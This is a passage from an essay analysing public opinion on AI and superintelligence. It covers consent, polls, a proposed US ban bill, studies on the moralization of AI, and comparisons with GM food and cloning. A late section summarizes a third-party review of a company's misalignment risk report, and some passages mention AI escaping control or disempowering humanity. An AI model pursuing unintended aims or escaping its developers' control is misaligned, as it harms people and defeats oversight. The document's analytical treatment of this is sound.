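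### Does lack of choice make people object more?

The best-known evidence comes from the engineer Chauncey Starr. His paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) compared the death rates of activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, with those of dangers they have little choice about, such as electric power. Starr concluded that for a similar benefit, the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk when the risk is voluntary.

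Starr inferred this from the risks people already lived with, which may not be risks they found acceptable. A family living next to a chemical works may be unable to afford to move. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues instead asked people to rate hazards. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic describes a group of qualities that tend to occur together, which he calls dread risk. Hazards that score high on it tend to be involuntary, uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears the danger, and superintelligence has most of these qualities. People see such hazards as riskier and want them regulated more strictly. But because the qualities tend to occur together, the ratings can't show how much the lack of choice matters by itself.

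In the experiment about Mary and her genetically modified tomatoes, participants were usually more disgusted when the eater didn't know the food was modified, although any danger from it was the same. This suggests that people object more when someone has no chance to refuse. But participants may have been reacting to the apparent deception, and their disgust at a story doesn't show that they would support a ban.

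A similar experiment on AI would be easy to run. Researchers could describe a superintelligence with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, tell half the participants that its developers had decided to build it, and tell the others that most of the world had voted for it. Any difference in opposition would be due to the vote, provided that both groups believed the 1% figure. Some participants might take the vote as a sign that the system was safe, so the researchers would need to ask them afterwards how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

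### "Strong public buy-in"

Consent became a political demand in October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes public support a condition for lifting the ban it proposes. It doesn't specify how much support would be enough, how to measure it or which countries' publics count. If a majority of Americans is enough, an opinion poll could establish it, but requiring a majority in every country would be nearly as demanding as Hansson's veto.

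Supporters of the statement describe it differently. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out the condition about public support. Yoshua Bengio wants both safety and "a much stronger say" for the public. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He adds that the institute did ask, and that people find it unacceptable.

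In the Future of Life Institute's own poll of 2,000 US adults, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% wanted superhuman AI either banned permanently or delayed until someone had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95% includes people who were unsure.

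The poll's main options made approval depend on safety, so it can't show how many people would object to a risk on the grounds that they hadn't consented to it. A separate question about who should decide the future of advanced AI is more informative. International scientific organisations came first, closely followed by national government agencies. Many Americans therefore seem willing to let someone other than AI companies decide for them.

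*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, of 2,000 US adults on its own survey panel. Respondents rated how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. Despite its title, the paper reports no question about whether people consent to the risk or whether developers need their permission.

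Sargent and colleagues also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", ahead of governments, private firms and partnerships between them. The researchers treat this answer as a lack of opinion. But we would also expect it from people like Leila and Daniel, who may not want anyone to operate a superintelligence. A follow-up question could have separated people who were undecided from those who rejected every operator.

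News organisations' polls don't isolate consent either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Someone could want that out of fear, or because they think people are entitled to govern themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports from the broadcaster's own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

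The Blue Rose poll comes closest to setting the danger aside, because it asks about a future in which AI has gone well. But it measures whether people want that future, not whether they think anyone has the right to impose it. A person might dislike that future but accept that a majority could choose it, or like it but resent the companies for choosing it alone.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In the US Congress, the demand for consent has mostly appeared alongside warnings of danger. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders drafted a bill to halt data centre construction. The draft (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the superintelligence statement and an earlier open letter saying that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders says in the announcement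 that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But most of the announcement concerns AI systems that have escaped their developers' control.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

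Ruth might find the bill too strict, since the ban would continue even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Leila might too, because the bill includes no process for the public to approve superintelligence later, although a future Congress could repeal the law. A board of experts would advise the new department, but the bill doesn't create a vote or a citizens' assembly. Passing it would still be a collective decision by elected representatives, which is closer to what Häggström asks for than leaving the matter to the companies.

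In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The article doesn't name anyone who commissioned the poll. The question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so people who wanted only a pause may have said yes to both, which would fit the CBS finding. The question also doesn't separate people who feared superintelligence from people who resented having no say.

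Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. By early December there was no sign that either chamber had acted on it.

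## How far moral conviction explains opposition to AI

Pollsters rarely ask whether people would still want to ban superintelligence if the danger disappeared. Psychologists have asked a similar question about more ordinary AI, such as chatbots and computer-generated art. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is partly moral, and that practical arguments alone may not overcome it. Moralization means coming to treat a preference or a practical question as a matter of right and wrong. One of the researchers, Yoel Inbar, also worked on the surveys of GM food, and the AI surveys used much the same method to look for sacred values.

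### Headlines and surveys

In the first of their four studies, the researchers searched 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language. They found slightly more of it in headlines on AI than in those on GM food or vaccines. Another version of the abstract reports surges in such language after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

Headlines show how journalists write, and moral language doesn't have to express a principle. Ruth, who would welcome superintelligence if it were safe, could have written "AI firm ignored warnings of harm to children". A popular new chatbot also gives reporters stories about cheating and copyright, which would add moral words to headlines even if no reader's opinion changed. The headlines are the only part of the research that follows moral language over the years, so the evidence for a shift is about the news, not the public. Michael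 Inzlicht, another of the researchers, goes further than this evidence when he introduces Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), saying the paper shows that attitudes to AI have shifted from preferences into something moral.

The next studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it. Most opponents said they would oppose the use whatever its consequences. They also gave the answers about quantity and other countries that researchers on GM food had taken as signs of a sacred value.

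If just over half of a use's opponents said they would oppose it regardless of the consequences, they would make up about 3% of Americans for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht accepts that only a minority has moralized AI, "despite how loud they are".

In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four uses of AI it covered: art, companionship and legal work. The fourth was probably chatbots, which Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists alongside the other three. Many Americans have used a chatbot, so opponents of chatbots may have found it easier to imagine a good one.

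### Disbelief, distrust and unpaid artists

Opponents of AI may be answering as Felix did about sentencing machines, without accepting that the risks could be small. When Royzman and colleagues checked for this in opposition to GM food, nearly all the absolutism disappeared. Repeating their checks for AI would be the most useful next study.

Disbelief is at least as likely with AI, since people who distrust AI companies may doubt any sentence that starts by supposing AI is beneficial. The supposition is also hard to understand for some uses. Someone might think an AI companion is bad for lonely people because the comfort it gives stops them from looking for friends. That person can't easily picture a version with great benefits and no drawbacks, since it would have to be a companion that didn't comfort people.

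Other opponents may believe the premise and have a moral objection that still depends on the facts. Imagine an illustrator, Carmen, who objects to AI art because companies trained their systems on her pictures without asking or paying her. She would sincerely say that no benefit to the public could justify this. Her objection is non-consequentialist, since it rests on what the companies owe her. But it would disappear if the companies used only pictures that artists had agreed to sell. Researchers who asked only about benefits would group her with people who think only humans should make art.

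Three people can give the same answer for different reasons. Felix doubts the evidence, Carmen objects because companies took her work, and a third person thinks art belongs to humans. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues are probably right that some opposition is moral, because Carmen's is. But their advice to address moral concerns means something different for each person. Felix needs evidence from someone he trusts, Carmen needs a contract, and the third person may not want anything an AI company could offer.

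### What a single factor can show

People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the others. To explain this, the researchers used structural equation models, which account for correlations between answers using hidden quantities called latent factors. In a model with one factor, each person has a single hidden score, and each question has a loading, which measures how closely its answers follow that score. If the loading is 0.7 for a question about art and 0.6 for one about legal tools, the model predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, between the answers. If people judged art and legal tools separately on their merits, a single score would fit the answers badly.

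A one-factor model fitted best, so the researchers infer that people have a general moral sentiment about AI rather than weighing the risks and benefits of each use. The summary that Marginal Revolution reposted describes this as "a global moral stance, dressed up in whatever practical language is available".

An attitude can be general without being moral. Suppose Ruth thinks that AI systems make too many mistakes and that the companies behind them are careless. She would rate AI lawyers, AI companions and AI art all poorly, and her answers would fit a single factor very well, although her reasons are entirely practical. So would the answers of a person who just dislikes computers. The fit shows that one quantity is enough to explain the correlations, but the researchers have to decide what to call it.

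General attitudes to technology and corporations may explain the single factor behind people's views of different kinds of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer, and was among the leading predictors in every sample. The paper also cites research by Schepman and Rodway that links negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations. Someone who is pessimistic about technology or distrusts big companies has a reason to be wary of every kind of AI. Flanders and Nungsari didn't measure moralization, so their result doesn't refute the moral explanation, but it does mean we would expect a single factor even if few people had any moral intuition about AI.

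The early version also concluded from the single factor that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape the reasons people later give. This is Haidt's account of moral judgement, and it may be correct, but the model describes correlations between answers from the same survey. It would fit equally well if people had first feared AI in general and then come to see it as wrong.

The researchers also read people's written reasons and found that those who moralized AI typically justified themselves in practical terms. The reposted summary treats this as rationalization, arguing that someone who offers three reasons against AI that each collapse under mild scrutiny is probably feeling rather than thinking.

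People who give a new reason when their first is answered are not necessarily rationalizing, because they often have several reasons for a decision. Suppose a couple turn down a house because of the damp, the busy road and the price. If the seller fixes the damp and they then mention the road, they are not rationalizing. We would start to suspect them only if the seller dealt with all three problems and they still refused just as firmly. Even then, they might have a real reason that they found harder to say. A writer who complains first about the water that data centres use, then about factual errors, and finally says that writing is supposed to be difficult may have believed the last of these all along, and may have started with water because she expected other people to take it more seriously.

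### The grading task

In the fourth study, the researchers invited back participants from two of the surveys, 75 days after one and 573 days after the other, to do a grading task. Participants could use AI to help them, and would benefit if they did. Those who had moralized AI more in the earlier survey used it less. Each standard deviation increase in moralization was associated with a 42% decrease in use. If this is a relative change, someone one standard deviation above average would use AI for about 29 pieces of work where someone with an average score used it for 50.

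This is better evidence than another survey answer because people gave something up. The timing also rules out one kind of rationalization. People gave their moral answers months before the task, so they could not have been making excuses for a refusal in it.

Yet the delay can't show that moral conviction caused the refusal. Someone who had hardly used AI when surveyed might have disapproved of it then and been clumsy with it later. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of its uses (a correlation of 0.22). The link was stronger for specific personal uses, where the median correlation between experience and acceptance was 0.34. Lack of experience could therefore have caused both the high moralization score and the low use.

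Distrust is another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI grades badly may decline to use it even when it would pay, and would probably have opposed it in the survey too. Grading also raises moral concerns of its own. When Eriksson and colleagues asked about using AI to grade student work without human review, 33% of raters called it dishonest and 52% called it risky. A participant might refuse out of fairness to whoever wrote the work but not object to AI in other settings.

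To separate these explanations, the researchers could have people choose between AI and another tool that they disliked equally but had no moral view about, such as a badly designed spreadsheet. If those who moralized AI gave up more money to avoid it than others gave up to avoid the spreadsheet, moral conviction would be the better explanation. A sacred value should also hold when the reward rises, so someone who refuses to use AI for an extra dollar but agrees for fifty has an ordinary preference rather than a sacred value.

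### Five qualities that predict acceptance

Eriksson and colleagues tried to predict which uses of AI people would find acceptable, rather than asking opponents whether anything would change their minds. Their list of 100 items included the 20 ways of treating AI systems and 80 things that people might do with AI, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons.

In a pilot survey of 120 people, the researchers tested 12 moral considerations and kept the five that best predicted acceptance. In the main survey, participants ticked whichever of the five applied to a use of AI: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 to 7. The researchers used the share of people who ticked each consideration to predict the average rating.

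Two of the least accepted uses are letting AI determine criminal sentences without human review and having a romantic relationship with an AI robot. The model's prediction starts from a baseline, which differs between personal and organizational uses, and adds the share of people who ticked each quality multiplied by that quality's weight. For AI sentencing, 50% of raters called the use unnatural, and the weight for unnaturalness in organizations is −2.62, so the model subtracts 1.31 points.

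| | AI determines criminal sentences | Romance with an AI robot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.92 | 3.90 |
| Risk | −1.49 | −0.44 |
| Benefit | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| Dishonesty | −0.89 | −0.30 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.31 | −1.54 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.61 | −0.01 |
| Rating from the model | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| Actual average rating | 1.85 | 1.89 |

AI sentencing and AI romance are almost equally unpopular, but for different reasons. Risk counts most against AI sentencing, while unnaturalness counts most against AI romance, which 97% of raters called unnatural. If nobody had thought AI sentencing unnatural, the model's predicted rating for it would still be only 3.14, below the neutral point of 4.

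The weights in this example come from a model fitted to data that included both ratings, so the match looks better than a real prediction would. For their main result, Eriksson and colleagues therefore predicted the acceptability of each use from a model fitted to the other 99. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

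#### What averaging does

The 91.4% figure is for average ratings, which are much easier to predict than individual ones. A participant may have been in a bad mood, loved robots or misread the question, but averaging about 70 ratings for each use mostly cancels out these differences.

Eriksson and colleagues report that 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between uses of AI, and the other 63.3% came from differences between people and from chance. Averaging over 70 people divides the second part by about 70, to 0.9%, but leaves the first unchanged. Differences between uses therefore make up about 98% of the variation in the averages (36.7 out of 37.6).

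The model predicts 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, but averaging has removed nearly all the disagreement between individuals. The same predictions would account for only about a third of the variation in individuals' own ratings (0.914 × 37.6% is 34%). A company can use the model with some confidence to predict whether the public will accept AI judges more readily than AI teachers. It is much less useful for explaining why one person accepts an AI teacher and a neighbour doesn't, which is the kind of difference there is between Daniel and Tom.

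#### Whether risk and benefit are enough

The gap between 69.6% and 91.4% seems to measure how much non-consequentialist objections add, and Eriksson and colleagues interpret it in roughly that way. They argue that people may reject a low-risk, high-benefit use because it is dishonest or unnatural, and that such objections are not merely kinds of perceived risk.

The study measured risk crudely. Participants could only tick or not tick "risky", so a small danger counted the same as an enormous one. The share who ticked it was 94% both for a driverless car and for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, yet the car's average rating was 3.43 and the bombs' was 1.31. The obvious difference is how many people could die, which the model doesn't include. The gap in ratings can only be explained in the model by other factors, such as unnaturalness: 62% called the nuclear use unnatural,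 against 28% for the car. Some of the apparent effect of unnaturalness may therefore be due to the severity of the possible harm. If participants had rated how bad the outcome could be, risk and benefit might have explained more than 69.6%.

People may also object to the other qualities because of their consequences. Reduced accountability matters partly because officials who can't be blamed for a mistake have less reason to avoid it. A person who calls AI dishonest may expect its deception to harm people.

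Unnaturalness also correlated with benefit, at −0.62 across the 100 uses, so the uses that more people called unnatural were generally ones that fewer people called beneficial. This was the strongest correlation between any two of the qualities; the average, ignoring sign, was 0.26. Participants may have used "unnatural" for things that seemed pointless, such as making a pet more intelligent by merging it with AI (87% unnatural, 10% beneficial). Or they may have been unwilling to credit something unnatural with any benefit, as Liu and Ditto's research would suggest.

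The overlap is only partial. Unnaturalness still predicted lower ratings for personal uses, organizational uses and the treatment of AI after controlling for benefit, while benefit was a clear predictor only for personal uses. Calling something unnatural evidently expresses an objection that ticking "risky" or leaving "benefit" blank doesn't capture. This might be Daniel's objection or unease about a danger that people can't name.

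#### The stricter check

The same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so someone who hated a use of AI might have ticked every bad quality out of general hostility. The averages would then be correlated even if the qualities did not influence anyone's judgment.

To deal with this, Eriksson and colleagues split the raters of each use into those who found it unacceptable and those who found it acceptable. They calculated how often each group ticked a quality, then averaged the two rates so that the groups counted equally regardless of size. With these measures, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure.

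Suppose 90% of people reject one use of AI and 10% reject another. In both cases, 80% of those who reject the use call it risky, as do 20% of those who accept it. The ordinary measure of risk is then 74% for the unpopular use (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) and 26% for the popular one. The stricter measure is 50% for both, so risk no longer predicts how many people reject a use. That is correct if people call a use risky because they have already rejected it. But if they reject it because they think it is risky, the stricter measure removes a real cause along with the bias. The 46.6% figure is therefore probably too low, and the 91.4% figure is probably too high.

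The check also showed that the two groups had similar ideas about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which were more unnatural (0.55), but hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). A use of AI can seem unnatural even to someone who approves of it, but people's views of its benefits seem to depend heavily on which group they are in.

### A German survey in which risk and benefit were enough

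*Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Brauner and colleagues, examined 71 scenarios about AI in Germany. According to Eriksson and colleagues, perceived risk and benefit explained almost all of the variation in how much people valued the scenarios, and benefit mattered more than risk. This leaves little variation for unnaturalness or dishonesty to explain.

Participants in the German study judged the value of scenarios that mostly described what AI might become able to do or bring about. Participants in the American study judged whether it was acceptable for people to do certain things with AI, such as deceiving it or letting it choose their friends. A judgement of value is close to a judgement of benefit, so it isn't surprising that one predicts the other. We also blame people for their actions but not for outcomes that nobody chose. For example, we might call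 an employer dishonest for hiding the use of AI from job applicants, but we wouldn't call a rise in unemployment dishonest.

Both results could therefore be right. People may think mainly about gains and losses when they consider whether an AI future would be good, but also apply rules about conduct when they consider what someone may do with AI. Policy questions can be framed either way, by asking whether superintelligence would be good for the world or whether a company may build it.

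### Principled opposition to autonomous weapons

Giving a machine the decision to kill is perhaps the clearest case in which people might object to AI on principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* tested whether such a principle affects how people see military AI in general. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI:

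- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention

People in every country preferred the three non-lethal uses to the three lethal ones, and liked the autonomous defence system least. But they weren't strongly against even that system, whose average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

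Agreement with the survey's three statements of principle against autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. People one standard deviation more opposed in principle were 0.02 standard deviations less supportive, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The difference was 0.08 for the three lethal uses and 0.17 for the autonomous defence system. People more opposed in principle were, if anything, slightly more supportive of the non-lethal uses.

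So people apply the principle to the cases it covers and not to other military AI. Someone can think that a machine must never decide to kill and still want one to analyse satellite photographs, just as Nadia can let a machine set parking fines. This counts against the idea that principled objectors are hostile to all AI and use the principle as an excuse.

The principle was surprisingly weakly linked to opposition even where it applied most directly. People who believe that machines should never make life-and-death decisions ought to firmly oppose a machine that destroys enemy units by itself, but the difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. One explanation is that the question described a *defence* system, and the researchers expect a stronger link for an offensive weapon. Another is that people agree with an absolute statement in the abstract but relax it when they consider a specific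 case, as Baron and Leshner found with engineered wheat.

People's general opinion of AI mattered far more. Support for military AI was 0.63 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived benefit to society, and support for the autonomous defence system was 0.74 higher. People who were readier to use military force were also more supportive. General opinion predicted support consistently across military uses, which the moral principle mostly did not. If the same is true of art, companions and legal tools, the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found may be closer to a general opinion of AI than to a moral principle.

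Contrary to the researchers' expectations, respondents who saw greater risks from AI, including job losses, loss of control and threats to human existence, were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.13) and of the autonomous defence system (0.19). They may have reasoned that if AI is so powerful, their own country should have it before its enemies do. Alternatively, people who think AI is important may rate both its dangers and its military uses highly for that reason. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would complicate the picture of Ruth, whose fear leads her to support a ban.

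### Using AI, approving of it and banning it

None of these studies asked about superintelligence. People who object to AI art are unlikely to be thinking of catastrophe, so their opposition is more likely to rest on concerns about craft, honesty or human contact. People who object to superintelligence on principle can also cite a danger that some experts take seriously. Moral conviction could therefore explain a large part of the opposition to AI companions but only a small part of the support for a ban on superintelligence.

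A rough calculation suggests that opponents of superintelligence and opponents of everyday AI are not the same people. In the survey that Mousicos reported, 58% of US voters opposed superintelligence, while at most 44% of Americans opposed any one of the uses that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied. If the samples are comparable, at least 14% of people (58 minus 44) oppose superintelligence but not the least popular of those uses. For the use that only 6% opposed, the figure is at least 52%. Most opponents of superintelligence must therefore accept some everyday AI, so a general moral aversion to AI can't motivate all of them.

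Flanders and Nungsari draw on Koenig's distinction between three things that studies of "acceptance" often conflate: whether people will use AI themselves, whether they will let it make decisions, and whether they think society should adopt it. The grading task concerns the first. It shows that people who moralize AI avoid it, but people can avoid AI without wanting to stop others from using it. The ratings of AI judges and autonomous weapons are mostly about letting AI make decisions, while the German scenarios and the question of whether AI is good for humanity are about whether society should adopt it.

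A law against an AI system forces the decision on people who disagree, so some people who think developers shouldn't build the system may still not want the government to forbid it. Even when people object to AI art or companions regardless of the consequences, they are judging those uses, and we can't read their answers as support for halting AI development.

The best evidence on policy is still the link Bullock and colleagues found between worry about harm from AI and support for bans, but they didn't measure moralization. Researchers could measure worry, moralization and distrust in the same people, and ask them whether they would still ban superintelligence if it were safe. Until then, the 42% drop in use, which is evidence about who will refuse to work with AI, is hardly any evidence about who will vote to stop it.

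## Whether AI resembles genetically modified food and cloning

Public opposition went further than experts' risk estimates warranted for GM food but not for human cloning, although the two are often cited together as examples of excessive opposition. AI might resemble one of them, or neither.

| | GM food | Human cloning | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts estimate | Eating it is no riskier than eating conventional food; broad agreement | Very dangerous for the child; broad agreement | From a very small to a substantial chance of catastrophe; wide disagreement |
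| Whether a person can opt out | Mostly, by buying other food, but not from effects on the environment | Adults can; the cloned child can't | From using a chatbot, but not from a catastrophe |
| Whether the public sees benefits | Shoppers see few | Almost none | Many people do in everyday uses |
| Whether familiarity has softened opinion | Perhaps somewhat in Europe | No, although it did for IVF | Not so far |
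| What policy resulted | On sale in the US; strict rules in Europe, which are now loosening | National bans, such as Britain's, and a non-binding UN declaration | Some regulation, but no ban on superintelligence |

### What experts estimate

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the future of AI. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026, including their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts this chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

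In the example of Ruth, Priya, Daniel and Tom, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, so the expected loss was 1 point against benefits worth 10. The technology would still be well worth having at 2%, but at 10% the expected loss would equal the benefits. Although the points are invented, they show why someone who accepts the experts' figures could be for or against building superintelligence, depending on how fast they expect AI to improve.

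The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert thought this 62% likely and the median superforecaster 70%, but members of the public said 35%. The public was less worried than the experts about this risk, although it had been far more worried than the scientists about GM food.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures over a much shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, so they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced new safeguards. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. These percentages are weak evidence of the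 chance of extinction, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone.

Other researchers seem much calmer. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, while 11% named malicious use. 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. However, people's main worries don't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could put the chance at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

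All these figures depend on who answers. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 researchers, but their results include only about 4% of them. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, but people who go to a talk about extinction are probably already worried about it.

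Experts have no agreed estimate of catastrophic risk from AI, so there is no standard for saying that public caution exceeds theirs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science on losing control of AI "nascent" and reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the danger is urgent enough to slow development. Unlike opponents of GM food in 2016, people who want superintelligence delayed because it might be catastrophic have many experts on their side.

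The public does differ from experts about benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Many people therefore resemble Priya, who opposed a technology because she saw nothing to gain from it. Everyday AI may resemble GM food more than superintelligence does, because most experts think the benefits of everyday AI are at least as large as its risks and much of the public disagrees.

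### What a safety review of current models can show

The reviews that assured people GM food was safe to eat drew on decades of evidence. The nearest equivalents for AI are much more limited. One is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by three staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It assesses the AI company Anthropic's claim that the models it had in July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

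Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Felix, who asked who had tested the sentencing machine, would also have questions about this review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a sceptic has less reason to be reassured by this review than by the National Academies' review of GM crops.

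METR had far more access to Anthropic's private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A person can accept both judgements and still want to stop the next generation of models, which may be strong enough to do real harm.

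### Choice, benefits and government action

Most shoppers who dislike GM food can buy something else, and nobody has to clone themselves. People can also refuse to use a chatbot, but they have less control over whether their employer or hospital uses one, and they can't opt out of an AI catastrophe. In this respect superintelligence is more like GM pollen that blows into a neighbour's field than a GM tomato. People like Leila, who objects to companies gambling with her life, therefore have a complaint that they wouldn't have against a supermarket selling GM food.

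AI has an advantage over GM food and cloning because people can see what it does for them. GM crops mostly helped farmers, who are a small part of the population. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many Americans use AI regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, found that three-quarters expected AI to be at least somewhat beneficial for society.

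That may be one reason governments have treated the technologies differently. Almost nobody loses anything from a ban on human cloning, and Europeans who went without GM food had plenty of other food. A ban on advanced AI would cost companies a great deal of money, and many voters might miss what it could do for them. Governments have still begun to intervene. In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research reports that the median expert sees a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

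### Expecting extinction without making it a priority

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll of Americans, 38% were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned (cited in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

These fears seem to have little influence on what people want politicians to deal with. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 25% of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so only about 2% expected extinction and named it. Most of the 6% must have had another concern, such as jobs.

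The 27% are more pessimistic than most experts, but they don't behave as if they had a sacred value at stake. Absolute opponents of GM food considered the subject more important than other opponents did. If a large share of voters felt that way about AI, we would expect more than 6% to put it near the top of their list.

The poll is not decisive, though, because few concerns make a person's top two. Nearly nine in ten Americans think cloning humans is wrong, but probably few of them vote on it. They can find it unthinkable and still worry more about rent, because nobody is about to clone a child. Daniel might feel the same about superintelligence if he thought it was decades away.

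The answers are even harder to reconcile with Ruth's kind of objection, because someone who judges by consequences and expects everyone to die should care about little else. Perhaps some of the 27% were thinking of the distant future, or thought politicians could do nothing about the danger. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement without believing it the way they believe petrol is expensive. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. If he is right, the poll shows that many fears about AI are shallow, whichever kind of objection lies behind them.

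### How far the moral analogy goes

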